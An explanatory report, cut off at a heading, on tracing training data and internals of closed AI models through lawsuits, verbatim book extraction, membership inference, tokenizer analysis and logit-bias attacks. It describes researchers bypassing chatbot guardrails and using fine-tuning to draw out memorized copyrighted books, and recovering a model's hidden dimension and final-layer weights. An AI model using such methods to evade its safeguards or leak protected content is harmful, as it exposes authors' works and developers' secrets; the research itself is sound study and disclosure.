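In a US lawsuit, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Discovery in *Bartz v. Anthropic* showed that the company had downloaded pirated books. According to Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling, Anthropic took about 200,000 books from Books3, at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen) and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror.

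The case also revealed that Anthropic acquired some books legally. In 2024, it hired Tom Turvey to obtain "all the books in the world". The company bought millions of printed books, and contractors cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

Anthropic's California summary mentions none of this. Johnston considers both the pirated collections and the scanning serious omissions, because AB 2013 covers models going back to 2022. He is probably right that an ordinary reader would never guess either from a phrase like "may include material covered by third-party intellectual property rights". It's harder to say whether Anthropic broke the law. The summary does mention data from commercial arrangements with third parties, and Anthropic could argue that this covers the books it bought and had contractors scan. Downloading pirated books also doesn't prove that Anthropic trained a released model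 on them.

The novelist faces the same gap. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of the piracy claims came with a searchable list of roughly 480,000 works. If her novel is on the list, she knows that Anthropic downloaded it from LibGen or the Pirate Library Mirror, but not whether any version of Claude was trained on it. If it isn't on the list, Anthropic may still have had a copy, since the list left out books without a timely US copyright registration.

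In *Kadrey v. Meta*, court documents showed that Meta had downloaded books from LibGen, a pirate library, and used them to train Llama. According to an internal message, the company approved LibGen for Llama 3 after employees had taken the matter to "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg. Meta had been more open in 2023, when its paper on the first Llama model named Books3 as a source. For Llama 3, it told the public only that the data came from "publicly available sources", a phrase that can also cover pirate libraries.

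OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed two collections called Books1 and Books2 without explaining where they came from. Through discovery, the authors suing the company learned that employees had made them from LibGen copies and that OpenAI had deleted them in 2022, before the lawsuits began. The judge in the Meta case found training on such books to be fair use, and Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that 13 authors asked to appeal.

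The suits over Grok have revealed less so far. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that two publishers and a group of authors allege that the companies behind the chatbot pirated their books to train it. Discovery would have to show whether the allegations are true.

All of these findings concern data that companies gathered years ago, and the public has seen only selected parts of the record. Courts use protective orders to keep confidential material between the parties, and these orders normally cover the training data itself. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a September 2024 order set terms for the plaintiffs' side to inspect OpenAI's training data. Inspectors had to use a secured computer without internet access, sign a confidentiality agreement and leave recording devices outside. An inspector who found the novelist's book in the data would not be free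 to tell her. xAI later cited that order in its motion against AB 2013 when arguing that information about datasets is a trade secret.

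## Can a chatbot be made to reproduce its training text?

The novelist could also test the model by giving it the first lines of a chapter and seeing whether it continues in her words. If it reproduces a long passage exactly, she has strong evidence that the passage was in the training data, but a failure to do so is little evidence that it wasn't. Asking the model whether OpenAI used her book would be pointless, because it has no list of its training documents to look up.

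### Why a long match is evidence

Training on a passage once usually changes the weights only slightly. If the passage appears many times, the changes add up, and the model may give the right token a very high probability at every step, so that it can write the passage out. Repetition only partly explains memorization. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) note in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that nobody fully understands why models memorize some training text and not the rest. Larger models tend to memorize more, and some outsiders use this pattern to estimate the size of closed models.

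Researchers usually require an exact match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they call something extraction. Shorter matches can easily be coincidence. If a novel contains the sentence "It was already dark and the last ferry had gone," a chatbot writing an unrelated story might match five words of it with "it was already dark and". Many writers have used that phrase, so the match isn't evidence that the chatbot is reproducing the novel.

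The longer a matching passage is, the less likely it is to be a coincidence. As a rough estimate, assume that ten words are equally plausible at each point in a sentence. The chance of producing a particular five-word phrase is then one in 100,000, so a chatbot would produce it about once, on average, in a novel's worth of text (about 100,000 words). For a particular 37-word passage, the chance is one in 10³⁷. Real sentences are more predictable, but coincidence still stops being a reasonable explanation well before 37 words.

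The passage also has to be distinctive, since a model can count from 1 to 100 without having memorized any document. And it can't have come from the user's prompt or from a web page the chatbot has just opened. If all these conditions hold, the text must be stored in the weights in some form, because the model has nowhere else to get it.

### Two hundred books in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, the pirated collection that featured in several of the lawsuits. Because they could run the models themselves, they could calculate how likely a passage was to appear instead of waiting for it.

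They cut each book into overlapping windows of 100 tokens, starting a new one every ten characters. *The Great Gatsby*, with about 270,000 characters, gave roughly 27,000 windows. In each window, the first 50 tokens served as the prompt, and the researchers calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, each given everything before it:

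*p* = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

The product shrinks quickly. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, *p* is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 50% per token, it is less than one in a quadrillion. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%, or one exact copy in about a thousand attempts, which requires an average of about 87% per token. A model almost never gives 50 tokens of a book a probability that high unless it has memorized them. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, the 30-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 reached 35%, or roughly one attempt in three.

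Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984* almost entirely. When the researchers gave it just the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

An author can therefore learn hardly anything about her own book from an average rate of memorization. Cooper and colleagues think their results are awkward for both sides in court. One model can recite *Harry Potter*, which fits poorly with companies' argument that a model holds only statistical correlations. But most of the models did not reproduce most of the books, so authors' description of models as giant copy machines fits poorly too. The differences between books also make it harder for one group of authors to sue on behalf of all the others.

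The method needs the probability of every token in the passage, and closed chatbots return few or none of these. It also counts only exact matches, so it can miss a copy with a changed comma. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that a model can sometimes produce near-verbatim copies of a work that nobody can extract word for word. Cooper and colleagues say their later work found that many passages close to the 0.1% threshold came out almost word for word on a single try.

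### *Harry Potter* from four chatbots

Developers train commercial chatbots to refuse such requests and may also filter their output, so these findings might not have applied to them. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial chatbots between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more. They supplied no other text from the book, so everything after the opening had to come from the model. They had to bypass guardrails for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 began reciting without this step.

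The team measured success by near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that appear in the output in long, nearly exact passages and in the right order. Their software finds every run of words that the book and the output have in common. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards anything shorter than 20 words. Then it joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100 words. Finally, it counts the matching words in the blocks that remain and divides by the total number of words in the book.

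For example, if the output contains 60 words of the book, three changed words and then another 55 words of the book, the software joins the two runs and counts 115 words. It does not count a run of 60 words with no other match nearby, even though that is well above the usual threshold. The measure is therefore more likely to miss memorized text than to count a coincidental match.

The table shows the best run for each chatbot on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs don't include the initial step of getting the chatbot to start.

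| Chatbot | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of the run | Guardrails bypassed to start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

Even the 4% from GPT-4.1 amounts to about 3,200 words. That chatbot refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so the figure reflects when it refused more than how much it had memorized. The four percentages also can't be used to rank the chatbots, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each one and did not try to find the maximum for any of them.

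Extraction also worked unusually well on *Harry Potter*. The team tried thirteen books, choosing most of them because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily, and most experiments still recovered 10% or less of the book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, reproducing more than 94% of four books: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*. It wrote scenes with the right characters and much the same events, but in different words, so the software correctly did not count them.

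As a negative control, the researchers also tried a novel published on 31 July 2025. The developers had finished collecting training data for all four models by then, so the method should have found nothing. None of the chatbots could continue the book from its opening lines.

The team told the four companies about the results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when that period ended. All four models are now out of date, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of newer ones such as Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. The results are good evidence of what these earlier models had memorized, but it is still unknown whether a user could get a whole novel out of a current chatbot.

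### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, March 2026) made a stronger claim, using the fine-tuning that some developers offer to paying customers through the API. The team trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a single author's books to expand plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books not used in the fine-tuning. They reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single passages of more than 460 words.

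After fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels, GPT-4o reproduced long stretches of a book by a different author, *Between the World and Me* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Liu and colleagues concluded that the books had been in the weights since pretraining and that post-training only hides them. They saw the same pattern in Llama 3.1 405B, where they could compare the model at each stage. Their score for the books they tested reached 92% before post-training, fell to between 10% and 25% after it, and rose to between 50% and 80% after fine-tuning on Murakami.

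These percentages depend on how the team counted. For each passage, they generated 100 outputs, found every run of five or more words that also occurred anywhere in the book, and marked those words in the book as covered. They excluded runs that also appeared in the summary. The score is the share of the book's words marked as covered.

In May, Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) quoted a paper by Liu and colleagues that asked why anyone would respect a paywall if a chatbot could deliver the same text. By September, people involved in or considering copyright suits were asking Cooper about the paper by Liu and colleagues. Cooper responded that month with a detailed critique, arguing that the method behind the paper's headline figures was invalid.

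Cooper objects mainly to the five-word minimum, which is far short of 37 words. Adding up thousands of weak matches doesn't produce a strong one. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the score was between 20% and 51%, even though no single output had more than 20 consecutive words from the passage the model was supposed to be writing.

The prompts may also have revealed some of the text. Suppose the novelist wrote "Clara and Tom walked down to the harbour", and the summary in the prompt describes how Clara and her brother Tom decide after dinner to walk down to the harbour. A capable model could easily produce her eight words without having been trained on the book. The software would still count them, because the summary and the output never share five words in a row.

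A negative control would show how much of the score comes from such effects. Cooper suggests running the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, as Ahmed and colleagues did with one novel. Liu and colleagues instead fine-tuned the models on machine-written stories and found much less extraction. GPT-4o's score on *The Handmaid's Tale* still tripled, from 6.3% without fine-tuning to 19.4%, without any sign of more memorization, as its longest exact passage remained at 18 words.

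Liu and colleagues do not mention the critique in the current version of their paper, but they report several relevant figures. When they scored a model's outputs for one book against a different, unrelated book, the average was 11%. This is the measure's baseline when there can be no memorization, and it is well below their averages of 35% for books by the author used in fine-tuning and 49% for books by others. However, the models in this test had not seen a summary of the book they were scored against, so the test does not rule out leakage from the summaries. The team also found almost no correlation between how much a summary overlapped with a passage and the length of the longest exact match the models produced. This suggests that leakage does not explain the long matches, but Cooper's objection was to the short ones.

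In the tests on other authors' books, runs of five to nine words made up 77% of the covered text, and runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6%. These long passages therefore made up only about 3% of a typical book. The share was much higher for a few books. GPT-4o's long passages covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 44% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*.

Cooper is right that the 85–90% figure does not measure how much of a book a model has memorized. But the long passages are evidence of memorization, and Cooper accepts that a model could not piece together 200 exact words from a summary. Fine-tuning seems to bring out memorized text that a chatbot would otherwise not reproduce, and for some popular books there is a lot of it.

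The argument about paywalls is much weaker, because a reader would need the book to write the summaries, and again to find the genuine fragments among 100 outputs per passage and put them in order. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500, far more than buying the 81 books would cost.

### What a failed attempt means

Ahmed and colleagues tried thirteen books, including *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance by Courtney Milan. Their copy came from Books3, so the book could easily have been in the training data, but all four chatbots failed to continue it. They also failed to continue the novel published in July 2025, which almost certainly wasn't in the data, so a failure on this test doesn't show whether a chatbot was trained on a book.

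A book can be in the training data and never appear in a chatbot's output. The book may have appeared only once in training, with none of it memorized, or the chatbot may refuse to reproduce it. The researcher may also have started from the wrong part of the book. When Ahmed and colleagues started from later chapters, they could extract memorized text from GPT-4.1 that their main runs had missed. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes what extraction attacks recover as a loose lower bound on everything a model has memorized. Researchers use statistical membership tests to try to detect text that a model was trained on but cannot reproduce.

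A successful extraction shows that the passage was in the training data, but not that the whole book was, or where the developer got it. Popular books are quoted all over the web, and Liu and colleagues found that books with more ratings on Goodreads, a site for readers, had clearly higher scores. They also searched two huge collections of web text for the longest passages they had extracted and, ignoring differences in capitals and punctuation, found about 87% of those longer than 150 words.

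Liu and colleagues regard the missing passages as strong circumstantial evidence that some developers trained on complete pirated copies, especially because 80 of their 81 books are in Books3 or LibGen. This is plausible, but the two collections don't cover the whole web, and a developer could have bought and scanned books, as Anthropic did with millions of them.

### Extraction in court

The most important ruling on extraction so far comes from Germany. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI in Munich because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in reply to simple prompts. In November 2025, the court treated the lyrics on the screen as copies and took them as proof that the model's weights also contained copies. Ahmed and colleagues note in their January 2026 paper that the ruling was under appeal.

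Researchers also make the first inference, from a model's output to what its weights contain, and *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) observes that the court relied heavily on findings from computer science. It also argues that people too often equate memorization, a technical property of a model, with copying in the legal sense. Whether weights that can produce a song count as a copy of it is a legal question that better experiments won't answer. In the same month as the court's ruling, the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store the pictures its developer trained it on, and rejected the claim that the model was an infringing copy.

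A court also has to decide whether evidence of an alleged extraction is valid. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) sets out conditions for valid evidence, partly because people who cite this research in lawsuits sometimes claim more than it supports. A judge could reasonably ask how long the matching passages are, how much of the text was in the prompt, and what the same procedure finds when applied to a book the model was not trained on.

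In the American cases against Anthropic and Meta, the judges noted that the authors had no convincing evidence of chatbots reproducing their books.

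## Can outsiders prove that a text was used in training?

Outsiders usually can't prove it unless the model reproduces a long passage or the owner planted something in the text before the developer collected it. A model may still respond slightly differently to a training text that it can't reproduce, and membership inference tries to detect this difference. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues tried this in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), with only black-box access to models built with services from companies such as Google and Amazon. One of their datasets came from hospital discharges, where membership alone can reveal something private about a patient.

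### How a membership test works

A text from the training data should surprise the model a little less than a similar text from elsewhere, because training raised the probability of its tokens. A common measure of surprise is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*)

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave the first token, *p*₂ the probability it gave the second, and so on. If the four tokens of a phrase have probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if there had been four equally likely tokens at every step.

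The tester then sets a threshold and classes every text with a lower perplexity as a "member" of the training data. To measure how well this works, the tester needs texts already known to be in the training data or not. Suppose the test flags 60 of 100 novels that were in the data and 10 of 100 that weren't. Its true positive rate is 60% and its false positive rate is 10%. That false positive rate is far too high for an accusation, because the test would wrongly flag about 100 of every 1,000 novels that the developer never used.

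Researchers often report a figure called AUC, which summarizes a test's performance across all possible thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member (a text used in training) gets a more member-like score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Perplexity alone is a poor guide, since a text full of common phrases gets a low score whether or not the developer used it. Other scores try to correct for this:

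| Score | What the tester calculates | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How well the model predicts the whole text | Log probabilities |
| Zlib | The logarithm of perplexity, divided by the size of the compressed text | Log probabilities |
| Min-K% | The average log probability of the least expected tokens, such as the lowest 20% | Log probabilities |
| Min-K%++ | The same, adjusted for how spread out the model's predictions were at each point | Log probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
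| Reference model | The model's score minus another model's score for the same text | Log probabilities from both models |
| N-gram coverage | How much of the text's second half appears when the model continues the first half | Output text only |

With most closed chatbots, outsiders can use only the last of these methods, which Hallinan, Jung and colleagues introduced in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025). They gave a model the first half of a text and collected 50 or 100 continuations. For each one, they measured how many words of the real second half appeared in matching runs of words, then combined the scores, for instance by taking the highest. Cooper's objection to counting short matches has less force here, because the test only needs texts used in training to score higher than texts that weren't.

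The method did well on Wikipedia articles, with an AUC of 0.84 for GPT-4, when the members were articles from before 2017 and the non-members were written after 1 March 2024. When Hallinan and colleagues instead compared old and new versions of the same articles, the AUC fell to 0.57. This task is harder because two versions of an article can share wording, but the drop also suggests that the method had partly been distinguishing old articles from new ones.

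### Why early results looked so good

Without a list of the training data, researchers have often used old texts as members and texts from after the model's training as non-members. But the two groups also differ in other ways, such as the events they mention, and a program can learn to spot these differences without consulting the model. For example, an article about a referendum in February 2023 is obviously not from 2016. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that simple classifiers of this kind could reliably separate members from non-members in the usual test sets, and concluded that the existing evaluations can't be trusted.

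Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) give an example of the same problem in *WildTrace*. They ran a perplexity test on mathematics problems and general questions, none of which the model had trained on. The test should have found no difference between the two groups, but it separated them with an AUC of 0.949.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers post-trained Olmo 3 7B themselves, using a model from the Olmo family, whose training data is public. They trained it on 2.15 million questions with answers, then on 260,000 pairs of better and worse replies, and then on 170,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for good answers. At each stage, they held back 250 examples in each of four subjects and compared them with 250 used in training. Classifiers given only the text had average AUCs of 0.52 to 0.53, close to chance (0.5), so the two groups were well matched.

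The best of 13 detection methods, Min-K%++, averaged an AUC of 0.558, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It reached 0.758 for general questions from the first stage, but 0.544 and 0.491 for those from the later two. The six methods based on the model's own output averaged between 0.49 and 0.50.

Detection also became harder as the amount of training data grew. One method had an AUC of 0.927 when Zhang, Liu and Wei trained the model on 20,000 examples, and 0.517 when they used a million. Impressive results from small experiments are therefore weak evidence about commercial models. But *WildTrace* covers only post-training and relies mainly on one fairly small model. Larger models tend to memorize more, so a commercial chatbot might be easier to test.

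### The missing comparison

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that even a much better test would not solve the problem. If the novelist finds that a chatbot's model predicts her 2015 novel unusually well, she still has to show that this would rarely happen with a model that had not trained on the novel. For that, she would need many models made in exactly the same way but without it. She doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and she couldn't afford the training anyway.

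The obvious substitutes all have weaknesses. She could measure how often the test is wrong about other novels that the developer can't have used, but the error rate may differ for hers. Using newer novels would also bring back the problem with dates. Researchers have tried to avoid that problem by choosing texts from just before and just after a model's cutoff date, but this works only for recent texts, and a developer may have collected a particular source years before the cutoff.

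The novelist could also compare the published book with her unpublished drafts. But the final version is probably more polished, and other people may have quoted or discussed it online. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on fan pages and Wikipedia, but never on the books, would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne". The test would then wrongly indicate that the developer had used the books.

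This is a convincing argument against treating a membership test as proof. The tests can still be useful, since a suggestive result might help persuade a judge to order an inspection of the training data.

Statistical corrections can help some auditors. *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining* (Yang, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) uses mismatched non-members to estimate the scores that well-matched ones would have received, then subtracts an allowance for error. The method assumes that similar texts get similar scores in both groups. It also requires texts known to be in the training data, which a developer could give an auditor but the novelist doesn't have.

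### Planting a random string

The novelist can create the missing comparison if she prepares before the developer collects her text. She generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in the code of her web page, where readers won't see it. She keeps the other 999 private. When a new model comes out, she measures how probable each string is under the model.

If the model was not trained on her page, nothing distinguishes the published string from the others, and the chance that it ranks first is 1 in 1,000. More generally, Zhang, Das and colleagues prove that the chance of a false positive is at most *k*/*N* when the test counts any of the top *k* places among *N* strings as a positive. Counting the top ten of 1,000 would give a false positive rate of at most 1%. She doesn't need to retrain the model, because the randomness comes from her random choice of which string to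 publish.

The draw has to be truly random, and the string must not affect anything else in the training data. Depositing the list with someone trustworthy in advance would also protect her from being accused of picking the string afterwards. If she tests many models and reports only the best result, the figure of 1 in 1,000 no longer applies.

Planting a string in a web page can show that a developer used the page, but the method cannot show that a developer used a novel published years earlier without one. The developer's software may strip out hidden text, and a string that appears only once may leave no measurable trace, so a failed test is weak evidence that the developer did not use the page. Ranking the strings normally requires log probabilities, which makes the method difficult to use on most closed chatbots.

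Watermarking spreads the random signal through a whole text. Software divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list and slightly favours green words when generating the text. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up the same preference, which can show in its output. According to Zhang, Das and colleagues, the preference is detectable when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. One author's work makes up a far smaller share of a commercial model's training text.

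### Pooling weak signals

Someone who owns many texts can combine the evidence from all of them, a method researchers call dataset inference. A small difference in perplexity can become clear over thousands of texts, just as a coin that lands heads 55% of the time is hard to tell from a fair one after 20 tosses but easy to tell after 2,000.

The tester calculates several membership scores for each suspect text and for each text in a comparison set that the developer can't have used. The tester uses half the texts to decide how much weight each score should get, and the other half to check whether the suspect texts look more like training data than the comparison texts do. The result is a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if only chance separated the two sets.

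Pooling also magnifies every other difference between the sets. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) shuffled one blogger's posts, split them into three groups and fine-tuned a model on one group. They then compared the other two, neither of which the model had seen. In all five versions of the experiment, the test wrongly indicated that the model had been trained on one of them, with *p*-values of 0.002 or less. Differences in the posts' subjects were enough to cause the error. An author could exploit this weakness by supplying a poorly matched comparison set.

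Zhao and colleagues propose training a program on the suspect texts and using it to write the comparison texts. They then check whether membership scores separate the suspect texts from the generated ones better than the wording alone does.

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hey, That's My Data!*, adapted dataset inference to closed models that offer fine-tuning. They fine-tune a model on some of the suspect texts and measure how much its continuations of the rest change. Texts from the original training data should produce a larger change than new ones. On GPT-3.5, for about $156, they got a *p*-value of about 0.00006 for books they took to be in the data and 0.711 for books outside it. But their book collection compares famous older works with recent ones, so age or fame may explain some of the difference. The method also did well on small open-weight models with properly matched texts,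 which is better evidence, but it still needs a matched set of unseen texts.

### Did the model train on the test?

Dataset inference might also detect benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index found that companies say little about this. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods on 25 open-weight models, most of them with known training data. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct, counting inconclusive answers as failures.

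When the comparison texts were well matched, ordinary dataset inference gave the right answer in 28 of 32 cases on the Pythia models, a family made for research. It did worse on OLMo 2. The developer had used the training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not those from two other benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, yet the method flagged all three sets at every model size. The false positives seem to have arisen because a benchmark's training and test questions may differ in difficulty or style. The method also failed to detect the training questions from a medical exam benchmark in any of the seven medical models trained on them.

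The version with artificial comparison texts usually found nothing, because a benchmark contains too little text to train a good generator. With generators trained on much larger collections, it gave 23 correct answers out of 32, up from 12.

The third method, CoDeC, shows the model another question from the same benchmark and measures whether this makes it less confident. A model trained on the benchmark should gain little from the extra example. CoDeC could roughly distinguish pretraining data from benchmarks the model wasn't trained on, but it gave similar scores to questions from the same benchmark whether or not the model had been trained on them.

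Zarzecki and colleagues also applied ordinary dataset inference and CoDeC to Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2. Gemma was the only family that dataset inference did not flag on GSM8K, and its CoDeC scores were lower. The researchers infer that Google probably didn't train Gemma on the GSM8K training questions. This is plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak because the same method often missed training on the medical questions.

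### What a tokenizer reveals

Outsiders can learn more about the overall mix of a developer's data. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is often public even for closed models so that customers can estimate their costs. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Data Mixture Inference* how to infer this mix from the tokenizer.

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text into a new token, and repeats. The published list of merges therefore records which pair was most frequent at each step. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, the 52nd merge is a semicolon followed by a new line, which indicates that the text used to train the tokenizer contained a lot of computer code.

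Suppose, with invented figures, that the pair "th" appears 30 times per 1,000 characters in English and 5 times in code, while a double space appears twice in English and 40 times in code. If the double space comes first in the list, the share of code, *c*, must satisfy:

40*c* + 2(1 − *c*) ≥ 5*c* + 30(1 − *c*)

This gives *c* ≥ 28/63, so code made up at least 44% of the text. Every later merge adds more inequalities. Hayase and colleagues count the pairs in sample texts of each kind and compute the mix that violates the inequalities least. In tests on tokenizers whose training mix was known, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for mixes of five languages and just over one point for mixes of five kinds of English text.

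Researchers estimated that code made up 63% of the training data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer, and that non-English text made up 39% of the data for GPT-4o's. Their estimates for the tokenizer of the first two Claude generations were 58% code and 17% books. They could not study Claude 3 because Anthropic did not release its tokenizer.

These figures describe the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. For the first Llama, the estimate was 23% books, while Meta had reported 4.5% for the model's training data. Hayase and colleagues think Meta probably used a different mix for the tokenizer.

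Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, estimate how common each individual token was from its position in the vocabulary. Their average error was as low as 3%, but about 15% when they calibrated the method on a single kind of text, such as code. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) classifies text that a model writes freely from an empty prompt, so it doesn't need the tokenizer. The estimated share of web content correlated strongly with the real share (*r* = 0.916), but users of a closed chatbot usually can't start from a truly empty prompt.

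A tokenizer may show whether a developer used a particular dataset. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced such tests, and Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) refined them in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*. Common strings become tokens whichever datasets a developer includes, so the useful evidence is in rare ones. If the vocabulary contains an in-joke that one forum constantly repeats, the tokenizer's training data may have included that forum's posts. Jain and colleagues compare the tokenizer with others that they train on known data. Their method was more accurate overall than the earlier ones, but the results were mixed when they allowed a false positive rate of only 1%. A single novel would be even harder to detect, because it is unlikely to repeat any name often enough to affect a commercial tokenizer.

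## Can outsiders infer a closed model's size and design?

In most cases, outsiders can infer a closed model's size and design only roughly. In 2024, researchers could measure one part of the design exactly, but providers have since restricted the API features that made this possible. Current estimates of a model's total size can easily be wrong by a factor of three.

A model's size is its number of parameters, also called weights. Its depth is the number of layers that process the text, one after another. Its hidden dimension is how many numbers represent each token between layers. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096.

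Developers of closed models usually keep all three figures secret. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, points out that without knowing the models' sizes, nobody can tell whether one model beats another because it was trained better or because it is bigger. Size also strongly affects what a model costs to run, so a customer who knew it could judge the price better.

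### Why scores give away the hidden dimension

After the last layer, the model has a list *h* of *d* numbers, where *d* is the hidden dimension. It also has a table of weights, *W*, with a row of *d* numbers for each token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies each number in *h* by the matching number in the token's row and adds up the results. For the whole vocabulary at once, this is:

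*z* = *Wh*

Suppose the vocabulary has only five tokens and *d* is 2. The table shows the scores after three different prompts.

| Token | Row of *W* | Prompt A, *h* = (3, 1) | Prompt B, *h* = (1, 2) | Prompt C, *h* = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| the | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| ran | (2, 1) | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| blue | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 | 3 |

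After prompt A, for example, "ran" scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. An outsider who saw only the three columns of scores would notice that column C is column A minus column B. This must happen because every column of scores is a mixture of the same two columns of *W*, in proportions set by *h*. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of columns A and B.

The rank of a table is the smallest number of columns needed to build all the others. Here it is 2, even though each column has five entries. In general, the scores from any number of prompts form a table of rank at most *d*. An outsider can therefore collect columns until new ones stop raising the rank, which then equals the hidden dimension.

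APIs return log probabilities instead of scores, but outsiders can easily correct for this by subtracting one token's log probability from all the others. A token's log probability is its score minus a number that is the same for every token after a given prompt, so the subtraction removes that number.

Rounding causes more trouble, because models typically calculate with only about three significant digits, so no column is an exact mixture of the others. Researchers therefore compute the table's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes to it. With complete data, these values fall sharply after the *d*-th, and the rest are mostly rounding error.

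### How researchers used this in 2024

Two teams published the idea at about the same time: Carlini, Paleka and colleagues in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. The APIs they studied returned log probabilities for only a few tokens at a time. Both teams got the rest by using logit bias, a setting that let customers raise or lower a token's score.

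*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains one version of the method. The researcher sends a prompt and notes the log probability of the most likely token, then lowers another token's score by 1 and sends the prompt again. If the top token had a probability of 50% and the other had 10%, the top token rises to about 53.4%, because the other now takes a smaller share of the total. The researcher can calculate the 10% from this rise. Repeating the step for every token fills in one column of the table. For a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the whole table takes about 410 million queries, or fewer if the API returns several log probabilities at once.

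Carlini and colleagues found that two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, had hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. For less than $20, they also recovered the weights of the models' final layer, except for an unknown rotation. They measured GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension too, and OpenAI confirmed the result but asked them not to publish it. That confirmation makes the result unusually good evidence about a closed model. Finlayson and colleagues put GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension at about 4,096. Nearly everything else about the model remained secret, including all its earlier layers.

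Major providers then removed or restricted logit bias.

### One log probability at a time

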